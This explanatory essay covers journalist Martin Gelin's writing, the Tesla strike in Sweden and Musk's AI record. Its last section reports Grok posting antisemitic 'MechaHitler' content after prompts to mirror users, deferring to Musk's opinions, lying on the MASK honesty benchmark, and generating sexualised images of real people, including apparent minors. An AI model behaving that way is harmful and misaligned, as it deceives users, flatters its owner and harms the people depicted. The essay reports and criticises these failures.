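# Martin Gelin on Elon Musk's power, politics and ambitions in AI

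## Who Martin Gelin is and what he has written about technology and the American right

Martin Gelin is a Swedish journalist and author who has covered the United States since 2011 for Dagens Nyheter, a national daily in Sweden. Most of his books are about American politics, and one, written with a colleague, is about Silicon Valley's technology companies. Elon Musk is relevant to both subjects because he runs the carmaker Tesla, controls the social network X and spent the first months of 2025 cutting the US federal government.

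Gelin had already worked as a journalist in the US for ten years when he took up the post, according to BookBeat's page for his book *Den amerikanska högern*. He also writes in English, and The Portobello Bookshop's author page, *Martin Gelin*, lists The New York Times, The Guardian, Foreign Policy, The New Republic and Boston Review among his outlets. The page credits him with eight books and regular commentary on Swedish television and radio. Three of the books are about Democrats: a 2009 book on Barack Obama's road to the White House, a 2013 collection of articles on Obama's compromises, and a 2016 book on Hillary Clinton's road to power. The two most relevant to Musk, one on the American right and one on the internet, were both finalists for the August Prize, Sweden's national book award.

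### The books on the American right

*Den amerikanska högern* ("The American Right"; Gelin's English biography calls it *The American Conservatives*) came out in 2012, when Donald Trump was a property developer and television host. It is a book of reportage in which Gelin, according to BookBeat's summary, goes from lobbyists in Washington to Christian families in the South, libertarians in Las Vegas and civilian patrols on the Mexican border. He connects this material by tracing a line from the conservative radicals of the 1960s to the right-wing populism of today. For a new edition in 2018, he added a foreword that ties this history to the 2016 election.

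If Gelin is right about the line, Trump's victory needs less explaining than it seemed to at the time. The usual puzzle is how a television celebrity with a xenophobic campaign could capture a major party, but on Gelin's account the party had been moving in that direction for half a century. This account may owe something to hindsight, since anyone who works backwards from Trump will find precedents for him. The date of Gelin's book is a partial defence. Benny Carlson, reviewing *The Right*, Matthew Continetti's 2022 history of American conservatism, points out that Gelin's book came before Trump's populist revolt. Gelin therefore thought the movement deserved a book while it was still losing presidential elections, though he could only extend the line to Trump afterwards.

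Swedish reviewers liked the book, and not only those on the left. Per Wirtén, in the left-leaning Dagens Arena, called it a must for anyone who wants to understand the US, and Janerik Larsson, in the centre-right magazine Neo, praised its reporting. These quotes come from a bookseller, which had reason to choose favourable ones, but Lars Trägårdh's is specific enough to be useful. He wrote in Sydsvenskan that Gelin refused to write in black and white and tried to understand the enthusiasm of young Republicans rather than confirm tired European prejudices about them.

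Gelin seems more alarmed in his later books, judging by their titles. In 2019 he and Erik Åsard published *Hotet mot demokratin* ("The Threat to Democracy"), which Carlson describes as being about right-wing populism in general and Trumpism in particular. He followed it with *Imorgon är jag långt härifrån* ("Tomorrow I Am Far from Here"), a farewell letter to America that is listed in Nextory's *United States of America* catalogue. In January 2025 the American publisher Prometheus brought out *The White Storm*, on how racism poisoned American democracy. According to Library Journal's review, Gelin starts with Thomas Jefferson, who owned people and helped write the declaration that all men are created equal. Gelin now traces the continuity back to the founding, and he follows race rather than the conservative movement. None of these three books is about technology.

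### *The Internet Is Broken*

In 2018 Gelin published *Internet är trasigt*, subtitled "Silicon Valley and the crisis of democracy", with Karin Pettersson. She had run the editorial page of the newspaper Aftonbladet for a little over seven years and then spent a year studying at Harvard and MIT.

Each wrote a foreword explaining how they came to the subject. Pettersson had received abuse and threats every day as an editor, and had come to think that social media create feedback loops in which the angriest people are the ones who get heard. Gelin begins with a seminar in New York just after the 2016 election, where historians, editors and political scientists discussed whether democracy was retreating around the world because of the injustices of the global economy, migration, or natural cycles of stability and chaos. Nobody mentioned the internet. Gelin thought national explanations were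 inadequate for what was happening in countries as different as the Philippines, Hungary, India and the US. He cites Freedom House, an American organisation that rates democracy in each country, as reporting that democracy had weakened in 133 countries since 2006.

In *Internet är trasigt*, Gelin and Pettersson (2018) argue that the change in technology has to be a central part of the analysis of the crisis of democracy, alongside changes in the economy and in social norms, and that the political and economic power of the technology giants concerns everyone. The thesis is more modest than the title, since both deny that social media alone explain the crisis, and Gelin adds that they are not even the foremost cause. This is sensible but rather hard to test, because a factor that is central but not foremost could have an effect of almost any size.

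Their argument is stronger when they follow a single case through, as with Facebook in Burma (Myanmar). Few people there had any other way of getting online. Facebook's deal with the state telecoms company, MPT, gave millions of people free access to a very restricted internet where Facebook was one of the few services that worked. The number of people online rose from 2 million to 30 million. Radical Buddhist groups and the military police then used the site to spread fabricated pictures and videos about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the Buddhist groups also used it to find politically active Rohingya to target. When Rohingya tried to document the violence, the authorities organised campaigns to get them suspended from the site. Human rights groups began pressing Facebook in 2016. The company banned some slurs and helped local media explain how to spot false news, but it had no office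 in the country. By the spring of 2018 more than 700,000 people had fled to Bangladesh, and the head of the UN's fact-finding mission said that social media, Facebook above all, had played a decisive part.

Gelin and Pettersson argue that this was avoidable because it followed from a series of political and commercial decisions at Facebook's headquarters, though they don't claim that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, wanted any of it. Their argument seems fair for the free-access deal and the missing office. It is less clear how much of the killing would have happened anyway, given that the army was willing to do it, and the UN's judgment doesn't include an estimate. Gelin's foreword cites a study of Germany, which found that attacks on refugees had risen by 50 percent in places where people used Facebook much more than the national average. He reports this as a correlation, which on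 its own can't rule out that those places differed in other ways too.

The other main source is Gelin's own time in California. For several years he travelled there regularly for Dagens Nyheter, rented small flats in Palo Alto and Cupertino, and went to product launches and informal meetings. He met people he admired, including idealists who were trying to make their employers more ethical. He was struck by how unwilling these companies were to talk about their influence, given how much they had. When he had coffee with employees of Google, Facebook or Twitter, he writes, he often heard small cries for help. Google's Swedish office would not give the two authors an interview. Gelin had been an enthusiast himself, and thinks he would probably never have become a correspondent without the new digital platforms, which makes his verdict a bit more interesting than a lifelong sceptic's. He writes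 that there had been reasons to be romantic about the internet ten years earlier, but that in 2018 there was no excuse for trusting the people in charge of Silicon Valley when they promised to repair what they had broken.

*Google, Facebook, and the Crisis of News and Democracy*, an English extract by Gelin and Pettersson published in Nieman Reports, discusses who should resolve that crisis. In the autumn of 2017, Richard Gingras, Google's vice president for news, came to Stockholm to promote a subscription service. The editor-in-chief of Dagens Nyheter asked him when Google would remove YouTube material that Nazis were using to harass journalists. Gingras answered that "the law is the law", and that Google could not judge what counts as real journalism. Gelin and Pettersson think this answer misunderstands Sweden, where the law allows nearly everything and the press regulates itself through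 a voluntary code of ethics. Propaganda sites that look like newspapers stay within the law but ignore the code, and they appear on Google and Facebook beside publications that follow it. A company run from California will keep encountering local arrangements like this one, and it has little reason to learn them.

Gelin and Pettersson therefore turn to legislation. India's telecoms regulator had banned Free Basics, Facebook's offer of free but limited mobile internet, which resembled the Burmese deal, on the ground that it violated network neutrality. A new German law gave large platforms 24 hours to investigate complaints about illegal content, with fines of up to 50 million euros. In France, President Emmanuel Macron wanted judges to be able to block paid posts containing misleading political information. Gelin and Pettersson conclude that as long as a handful of private companies regulate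 the world's news feeds, there is a risk that they will put their owners and stockholders ahead of the citizens of the countries they operate in. In a column for Social Europe, Pettersson argues more starkly that we cannot have all three of Big Tech's market domination, its business models and democracy at once.

These examples don't settle who should decide what stays online. The German law made Facebook hire a large number of moderators, so Facebook's own staff still decide, now with a financial reason to delete more. Macron's proposal moves the decision to a court, which is an improvement if one trusts the courts. But the same extract has a long passage on Maria Ressa, the Philippine editor who was facing online harassment and death threats under President Rodrigo Duterte, and few people would want Duterte's government to have such a law. Gelin and Pettersson grant that regulation is never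 easy to get right. They mainly argue that the existing regulators, Google and Facebook, had failed, and they have plenty of evidence for that.

### Musk, and what Gelin has written about him

In his foreword, Gelin briefly mentions that Twitter had just defended the right of Infowars, a far-right conspiracy site, to publish on the platform even though the site was plainly breaking the rules. This was in the summer of 2018, when Twitter was still publicly traded, four years before Musk bought it.

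Elon Musk was by then famous for Tesla and for SpaceX, which launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network. He also had a tunnelling firm, the Boring Company, and Neuralink, which makes brain implants. In April 2022 he offered to take Twitter private at $54.20 a share, a figure that The New York Review of Books explained as a marijuana joke, and he ended up paying that price. He renamed the network X. In 2023, as the magazine essay *How Elon Musk Went from Superhero to Supervillain* recorded, he founded an AI company, xAI, whose chatbot Grok is built into X; press reports from late 2026 use the name SpaceXAI. He then helped Trump win a second term. In early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a cost-cutting body that he had promised would save $2 trillion. *It's Musk's World Now* (Slobodian, Tarnoff and Guida, 2026) notes that he has since left DOGE but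 remains closely tied to the US government. By the summer of 2026 he had become the first dollar trillionaire, according to the Slovenian news story *Razvozlana skrivnost Elona Muska*.

Musk brought together Gelin's two subjects, technology and the American right. Other writers have written books about this. *The shifting politics of Big Tech* (Walker, 2026) reviews Jacob Silverman's *Gilded Rage*, which is about how libertarian technology billionaires, culture-war grievances and the cryptocurrency industry's ambitions came together in support of Trump. Slobodian and Tarnoff have a theory they call "Muskism". Gelin's two books predate these developments and should not be read as predictions about Musk. The 2018 book's concern about private owners does apply with some force to X, since one man now controls it, but this extends the book's argument to a later case, and Gelin should not be credited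 or blamed for it.

Only one text by Gelin about Musk is easy to find, a column on a strike by Tesla's mechanics in Sweden. The Guardian ran it in November 2023, and the American site Portside reprinted it as *Tesla May Have Picked an Unwinnable Fight With Sweden's Powerful Unions*. It covers Musk as an employer and doesn't mention his ownership of X or his AI company. Gelin was still writing for The Guardian in February 2025, when Musk was at DOGE, but *Will any Swedish politician defend the group most terrorised by the Örebro gun massacre?* (2025) is about a mass shooting in Sweden and Swedish politicians' reluctance to speak up for immigrants.

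Searches that pair Gelin's name with Musk, Twitter, X, Grok, xAI, DOGE, Trump or the investor Peter Thiel find no column on Musk from Dagens Nyheter. This is weak evidence that none exists, because newspaper archives are often closed to search engines and a Swedish newspaper's US correspondent would have had every reason to write about the purchase of Twitter and about DOGE. He may also have discussed Musk on Swedish radio, on television or in podcasts. Until more material is found, the Tesla column is the only safe basis for attributing any view of Musk to him.

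## The Tesla strike in Sweden: Gelin's forecast of 2023 and the outcome in 2026

In the Tesla column, Gelin predicted, with some hedging, that Musk would lose a fight with his Swedish mechanics. Musk won when IF Metall, the industrial union that called the strike, gave up in August 2026 after almost three years without an agreement. Most of what Gelin wrote about Sweden was accurate, but he misjudged Tesla. In particular, he underestimated how much trouble the company would put up with to avoid a contract that would have cost it very little.

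### Swedish wage bargaining

Swedish law generally leaves minimum pay and benefits to unions and employers, who set them sector by sector in collective agreements. German Bender, chief analyst at the progressive Swedish think tank Arena, wrote in October 2023 that these agreements cover 90 percent of all employees. A company can get an agreement by joining an employers' association that already has one. The Swedish Confederation of Transport Enterprises told Tesla about this option, but Tesla did not take it up.

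Signing an agreement benefits the employer because it brings a peace obligation, which bars the union from striking over matters the agreement has settled. This helps explain why, as Gelin notes, both employers and employees support the system.

No Swedish law requires employers to sign a collective agreement, and the state has no way to extend one to firms that refuse. Unions have to enforce the system themselves by striking and by calling on other unions for sympathy action, meaning strikes or blockades by workers elsewhere in support of a union already in dispute. The US and the UK ban sympathy action, but in Sweden it can be severe. When Toys R Us entered the country in 1995 and refused to sign, other unions blocked its deliveries, rubbish collection, post and bank payments, and the company conceded after three months.

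Gelin writes that Sweden has fewer strikes than its Nordic neighbours because the unions are so strong that they only need industrial action as a last resort. *Avtalsrörelsen och lönebildningen 2025* (2026), the annual report of Medlingsinstitutet, the state mediation office, supports this. The Tesla conflict caused more lost working days in 2025 than any other dispute in the country. Only about 80 mechanics were on strike at its height, so there cannot have been many large strikes that year.

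### Gelin's argument in November 2023

Tesla's Swedish subsidiary, TM Sweden, had refused for five years to negotiate an agreement for its repair shops. Shortly before the strike, its representatives withdrew from further negotiations after a meeting called by the National Mediation Office. They cited a corporate policy of not signing collective agreements in any country. The mechanics stopped work on 27 October 2023. Portside dates Gelin's column to 21 November, 25 days later.

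Gelin thought it was no coincidence that the world's first strike against Tesla was happening in Sweden, where unions were powerful and strong support for collective agreements had survived several decades of social change. Even a right-wing government had not brought many calls for a different model. He reported that the dispute had spread to dockworkers, postal and delivery workers, cleaners and car painters, who were all refusing to work with Tesla products, and that Stockholm's largest taxi company had stopped buying the cars. He expected that Germany might be next, since Tesla has factories and far more workers there, and the union IG Metall had said it was ready to negotiate if the workers asked.

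Gelin cites Klarna, the Swedish payments company, as a precedent because it had just given way after resisting an agreement for several years. He adds that Spotify was coming under more pressure to do the same. *Elon Musk calls strikes 'insane' as Swedish workers take on Tesla*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Times, makes the precedent look stronger by adding that Klarna signed shortly after the Tesla strike began and so averted a strike at its own headquarters. But Klarna's headquarters are in Stockholm, so a strike there would have hit the centre of the company, whereas Tesla's Swedish repair shops are a tiny part of a carmaker with 120,000 employees.

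Gelin then turns to the US, where unions had a good year in 2023. The United Auto Workers had won pay rises of 20 to 30 percent at General Motors, Ford and Stellantis. A strike by more than 75,000 workers at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente had ended in rises of more than 21 percent. After a 118-day strike, Hollywood's actors had won better pay and a framework of AI guardrails, which is the column's only mention of AI. Public support for unions was 67 percent, up from 48 percent in 2009, although unions organised fewer than one in ten private sector workers. Gelin argues that workers at the three big carmakers now earned significantly more than Tesla's, so American organisers would find it easier to make their case in Tesla's factories, and a defeat in Sweden would come at a bad time for Musk.

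From all this he infers that Tesla "may have picked an unwinnable fight". "Unwinnable" is a very strong claim, but "may" removes most of its force. Gelin is similarly careful when he writes that the conflict "could" have global implications. The most direct prediction comes from Susanna Gideonsson, who led the Swedish trade union federation. She told him that the employees would get their agreement one way or another, and that if they didn't, "Then Tesla can leave the country." Gelin calls her remarkably confident and writes "if she is right". But he ends without hedging, writing that the mechanics had taken on the world's richest man and that the momentum was now with them. It seems fair to read the column as a forecast that the union would probably win.

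Many people agreed with Gelin. Jesper Hamark, an economic historian at the University of Gothenburg, also had Toys R Us in mind when he guessed that Tesla would not stay in Sweden without an agreement. Jacobin's *Tesla Has Bitten Off More Than It Can Chew* (2023) made its forecast in the title. Bender, more cautious, called the outcome "highly uncertain" in the first days of the strike.

### How Tesla won

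Bender's article, which Social Europe published and the American blog OnLabor reposted, is the fullest short account of the outcome. The strike ended on 19 August 2026 after 1,027 days, the longest Swedish labour dispute in a century. Bender writes that about 40 mechanics at ten workshops walked out on the first day, and about 80 were on strike at the peak.

Gelin's figure was 130, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla strike* also reports that about 130 mechanics walked off the job. The figures probably measure different things. Jacobin gives 130 as the number of workers the strike covered, and Bender reported in October 2023 that the first strike notice applied to about 120 union members at Tesla. So the union called out 120 or 130 people, and about a third of them walked out. Bender adds that roughly 40 percent of members did not join the strike, which fits the later peak of 80, about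 60 percent of 130. Gelin described all 130 as disgruntled mechanics who wanted an agreement, which made support for the strike look stronger than it was.

Gelin was right that the sympathy action would spread. Fourteen unions from four countries eventually took part, and unions issued roughly 100 notices of industrial action. Their members stopped delivering Tesla's post, cleaning its premises and collecting its rubbish. Electricians refused to work on its workshops or chargers, and Nordic dockers refused to unload its cars. Polls showed that a large majority of Swedes supported the union's demand.

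Tesla found a way round most of this, or put up with it:

- To replace the strikers, it brought in staff from its workshops in at least 14 European countries, using the Posted Workers Directive, the EU law that lets a company send employees to work temporarily in another member state.
- When dockers blocked the ships that carry cars, it sent the cars by lorry and passenger ferry.
- When workers at a Swedish factory refused to make a safety component, it moved production to a plant abroad.

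The courts helped the company less. Postal workers had stopped delivering licence plates for new Teslas, which Musk called "insane" on X. Ekblom (2023) reported in *Tesla scores a major victory in its ‘insane’ war* that a county court had issued a temporary injunction letting Tesla collect the plates, but the victory did not last. Tesla sued the postal operator, the Swedish Transport Agency and the electricity network companies that would not connect its charging stations, and Bender writes that it lost every case except one still before the Supreme Court. A week after the strike ended, the Labour Court also found in *AD 2026 nr 55* (Arbetsdomstolen, 2026) that Tesla had partly breached its duty to keep IF Metall informed, but none of these rulings could make Tesla sign a collective agreement.

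By 2026 the union's own members were complaining about how it had handled strike pay and tax, and about its demand that they all stand on picket duty for 40 hours. The mediators had given up the previous autumn. The union tried a new approach because, as IF Metall's chief negotiator Simon Petersson admits in Dagens Arbete's *Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken* (2026), none of its measures had directly threatened Tesla's business and the strike could have gone on forever.

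Dagens Arbete's *Teslastrejken tog slut på ett Teams-möte* (2026) describes IF Metall's plan to send strikers in four towns back to work, so that Tesla had to pay them as well as the staff it had flown in, and then call them out again soon after. Many members objected. A group went back in June, and Tesla sent them home on full pay because it had no work for them. It also began offering strikers money to resign. All the strikers in Malmö left. Petersson says the union had foreseen that strikers might leave, but not how quickly, and he suspects that telling the others about Malmö persuaded more of them to go. Two days before the strike ended, the last two strikers in Norrköping rang their local union official to ask what would happen if they refused.

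On 13 August IF Metall announced that it was ending its industrial action. According to its statement, in IndustriALL's *IF Metall ends industrial action against Tesla after almost three years* (2026), Tesla had bought out all the striking members, so industrial action could no longer have any effect. B.T.'s *En knap tre år lang strejke mod Tesla i Sverige slutter* (2026) puts their number at about 80. Bender says that Tesla bought out "most" of them, which is probably more accurate, since some had left the strike without a buyout. The deals contain confidentiality clauses, so it is hard to say how much Tesla paid.

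### Where the forecast went wrong

Gelin's argument depends on the unions being strong, their blockade spreading, and the blockade hurting Tesla enough that it would sign an agreement or leave Sweden. The first two proved true, but the third did not. When the dispute ended, Tesla was still in Sweden without an agreement, an outcome Gideonsson had not allowed for.

Bender argues that the sanctions work on companies with production and suppliers in Sweden. Tesla has around 400 employees in the country, and he thinks an ordinary firm of that size with its production there would have started negotiating within weeks. But Tesla makes no cars in Sweden, and it could staff its workshops from abroad and import its cars by another route.

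Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, finds that the strike did not reduce Tesla's sales. Registrations fell by about 67 percent in 2025, to 7,252, but Electrek attributes the drop to the backlash against Musk's politics. The timing supports that reading, since the strike was already more than a year old by then, though three years of pickets can't have helped Tesla's reputation.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Toys R Us was a foreign retailer and it gave in after three months. The larger difference seems to be that Tesla was willing to bear the cost of holding out. Bender had identified the reason in October 2023. An agreement in Sweden would have covered one or two in every thousand Tesla employees, so its direct cost would have been negligible, but a concession there could encourage unions in countries where Tesla has far more workers. Gelin saw the same connection,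 but he treated the possible spread to Germany and the US as a source of pressure on Musk, when it was also Musk's best reason to hold out.

This outcome was partly foreseeable in November 2023. Tesla's representatives had already told the mediators that they would not sign anywhere, and Gelin knew about the company's record against unions in the US. It would have been much harder to predict that Tesla would keep flying in mechanics for almost three years and then pay the strikers to leave. Searches found nothing Gelin has written about the strike since, so it isn't known whether he has changed his mind.

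Zettervall (2026), in *Fackets förödmjukande förlust* ("The union's humiliating defeat"), written for the magazine of the free-market think tank Timbro, says instead that IF Metall lost when the strikers finally abandoned it. Some evidence supports this. One mechanic who had been on strike since the first day told Dagens Arbete that he had lost confidence in the union and that Tesla had treated the strikers very well. Slørdal (2026), in *Tesla-streiken er over. Forbundsleder tar selvkritikk*, reports that Bender, who sympathises with the strikers, was surprised that the union had partly brought about the result itself. But the members had held out for more than two and a half years before the new tactic, and the official in Norrköping says that an agreement was all they had ever wanted from the strike. Their anger is a better explanation of why the strike collapsed that summer than of why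 the union had no way of winning by then.

### Whether the Swedish model still works

Not much has changed for other employers so far. Among companies of Tesla's size, collective agreements cover 98 percent of blue-collar workers, which makes Tesla an extreme outlier. In February 2026, during the strike, Medlingsinstitutet judged that Swedish wage formation was working well overall and noted that unions and employers were evidently satisfied enough to keep signing agreements. The Irish Times' *Musk won his battle with Swedish union* (2026) concluded in October that it was "still business as usual". Gelin's description of the model therefore still holds, even though his forecast was wrong.

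The worry is that other companies will imitate Tesla. *Tesla versus national models* (Bender, Greer and colleagues, 2026) compares Tesla's methods in Sweden, Germany and the US, and argues that the company may be the first mover in making such practices normal in Europe. It's too early to tell whether others will follow. An imitator would need a lot of money, a strong objection to unions and the ability to run its Swedish business with people and goods from abroad. That would be difficult for a company that manufactures in Sweden, but perhaps not for a foreign company that only sells and services products there. Such a company also now knows that no law requires it to follow the norm of signing a collective agreement.

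Marie Nilsson, IF Metall's leader, thinks the union's mistake was waiting too long to start organising workers after Tesla set up in Sweden in 2013. Bender also wants more recruitment, but he wants governments to make collective agreements a condition of public support for the green transition too. That could work on a company like Tesla where a blockade did not, but it would also give the state a larger role in a system that Swedish unions and employers have mostly run themselves.

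## Musk's warnings about AI and his conduct, from the Twitter purchase to 2026

Musk has warned about AI since at least 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that building it was like summoning a demon. He now runs an AI company, xAI, whose safety record is worse than those of most of its American competitors. Musk, his competitors and other writers have offered explanations for the gap between his warnings and his conduct. Gelin has no known column on Musk's X, DOGE, xAI or Grok, so he can't be said to support any of them.

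Musk acted on his warnings at first. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. That December he helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit, partly to keep Google from dominating the field. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a disagreement about who should control it.

### Twitter and the pause letter

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and promised to protect it as a "public square". Varoufakis (2022), an economist and former Greek finance minister, called this a clever diversion. He argued that Musk was rich but lacked "cloud capital", the platforms and algorithms that let their owners steer what people see and buy, and that he bought Twitter to get it. His argument looks perceptive now, since X gives Grok both a stream of posts to train on and a large audience, and xAI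 bought X in March 2025. But Musk had spent the summer of 2022 trying to get out of the purchase, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to acquire cloud capital.

Gelin's closest comment on this subject is his 2018 complaint about Infowars, which concerned Twitter's management before Musk. Twitter banned Infowars that September, and Musk reinstated its founder, Alex Jones, in December 2023 after polling users.

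On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. If the labs would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March but had not announced it.

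Musk didn't break the terms of the letter, although the dates look damning. The pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI had no system yet. Musk could hire researchers, buy chips and train a smaller model without breaking the pause. The first version of Grok, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own tests. The letter also suited him because of this threshold, since a pause would have held back OpenAI, which was ahead, and given a newcomer six months to catch up.

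### The 2024 election and DOGE

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024. Time puts his spending on the election at $288 million or more, and reports that his political action committee took over core campaign work such as door-to-door canvassing and getting voters to the polls. He also used X to boost Trump. The New Republic's *Elon Musk Has Always Been Like This. So Has Silicon Valley* gives a lower figure, more than $130 million, but it was published while Trump was still choosing his administration. Time argues that none of this would have been legal before *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let outside groups raise and spend unlimited sums. That slightly overstates the change, because rich individuals could already spend unlimited amounts of their own money independently of a campaign.

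Musk's choice of candidate had consequences for AI policy. President Biden had issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump repealed it on his first day in office, as the Republican platform had promised. Musk had said in Washington in September 2023 that AI needed a referee, so he had either changed his mind or cared more about other parts of Trump's programme.

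In August 2024, a month after endorsing Trump, Musk publicly supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required companies, including his own xAI, to write and follow safety plans for their largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

The government relied on Musk before he worked for it. Farrow (2023), in *Elon Musk’s Shadow Rule*, quotes a Pentagon official on Musk's role in the war in Ukraine: "We are living off his good graces." From January to May 2025 Musk led DOGE, whose staff used AI to help decide what to cut. ProPublica obtained the code of one tool, which an engineer had written to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool fed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract to an outdated general-purpose model. It listed more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.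 The engineer acknowledged mistakes but said that people would check the results. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list.

Musk had warned about a different kind of danger, so this doesn't directly contradict him. The conflict of interest is more serious. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DOGE was expanding its use of a customised Grok to analyse government data. The Department of Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pushed the department's employees to use any particular tool. In July the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got the same, which suggests that the government would have bought AI tools without Musk.

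### xAI's safety policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. Each framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. xAI published an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would have a revised version within three months, but in May The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the company had missed that deadline.

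The finished policy appeared on 20 August 2025, six weeks after Grok 4 went on sale. xAI had launched the model without the safety testing report that its main competitors usually publish. Boaz Barak, a researcher at xAI's competitor OpenAI, called the handling of safety "completely irresponsible".

The August policy does set numerical limits. Before releasing a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. By xAI's own measurements, Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time. Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, lied 49 percent of the time in its reasoning mode, just inside the limit. MASK's prompts are written to tempt models into lying, so a high rate is less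 alarming than it sounds. The limit is still generous, especially for a company whose founder thinks honesty will make AI safe.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded and whose letter he had signed, graded seven AI companies on safety. It gave xAI a D. The best grade was Anthropic's C+.

### What Grok did

Grok's worst failures came from hasty changes and Musk's wish for a chatbot that wasn't "woke". In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and promised to publish these instructions. In June Musk objected to a Grok answer that described right-wing political violence as more frequent than left-wing violence, and said he was working on it. In early July xAI added an instruction that Grok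 should not shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. xAI deleted the posts and temporarily stopped the bot from writing text replies. The next day Musk blamed the posts on Grok being too compliant with users and too eager to please.

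xAI gave a fuller account on 12 July. A change to the code around the bot had, it said, been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging. So when users posted extremist material, Grok imitated them. xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not at fault.

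This explanation is plausible as far as it goes, and more detailed than what many companies publish after an incident. But it describes the failure as a technical accident, even though the instruction about political correctness closely resembles what Musk had been asking for in public. Three days later xAI had to correct another fault. When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's statements on it. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it ought to agree with the company.

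A larger dispute, over sexualised images, began in late December 2025, when users on X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and would post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's X had sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors, but this doesn't answer the complaint, since most of the images showed people in very little clothing rather than none.

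On 9 January 2026, X limited the public image tool to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this insulted victims by turning an unlawful service into a premium one. Five days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

Regulators responded unusually fast. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the first complaints and restored it after X promised safeguards. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one two days later. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings on whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the platform, as EU law requires. French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris on 3 February. The EU had already fined X 120 million euros in December 2025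 for other matters, including misleading blue ticks and poor access to data for researchers.

The Verge reported in February 2026 on former xAI employees who were unhappy with the company's approach. One said safety was a "dead org" there. Another said Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he regarded safety as censorship. They spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but their account fits both episodes.

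### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Meanwhile, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. He claimed that it had been set up as a charity and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had turned it into a business. In February 2025 he also led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI. Fortune reported that he would withdraw the bid if Altman stopped the conversion to a for-profit company.

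Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the amount at stake at $150 billion. The jury found against Musk in May. Four weeks later, a judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

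Musk's own AI company, xAI, had meanwhile moved in the direction he objected to. He registered it as a benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to weigh the public good as well as profit. CNBC found that it had dropped this status by May 2024, when he was already suing OpenAI. In February 2026 he merged xAI with SpaceX. KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It* quotes The New York Times calling the merged company the most valuable private company on earth, and adds that the merger would let him pursue data centres in space and a stock market listing later that year.

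By then his public position on slowing down had become rather fatalistic. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 he said that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he didn't expect humans to stay in charge of AI far more intelligent than they are, and that the best one could do was give it good values. Someone who believes this could still support a slowdown that bound every company, as Musk had in 2023, but would have no reason to slow down alone.

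### Why Musk builds what he warns about

Altman thinks Musk wants to hold back a competitor. He said so in February 2025, when Musk bid for OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers made the same argument. The pause letter, the bid and the lawsuits all fit this explanation. Even Musk's offer to withdraw the bid fits, since OpenAI would have found it harder to raise money if it had remained a charity.

But Musk began warning about AI nine years before he had an AI company to protect, and he backed his warnings with his own money. His support for SB 1047 is also hard to explain as a business tactic, unless he expected the bill to hurt other companies more than his own. Competition seems to be a better explanation for his treatment of OpenAI than for his worries about AI.

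Musk's own explanation is that AI is coming anyway and that he can make a safer kind. In July 2023 he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that it "doesn't seem like that is realistic". A few months earlier he had told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build an AI that sought the truth above all, and that it would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are "an interesting part of the universe".

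Musk probably does believe that a dangerous technology is better in his hands than in Google's, since he helped start OpenAI for a very similar reason in 2015. But his argument also depends on xAI actually being safer, and the evidence of 2025 and 2026 suggests that it isn't. The theory itself is also weak, because an AI might find humans interesting and still treat them badly, as people do with many animals they study.

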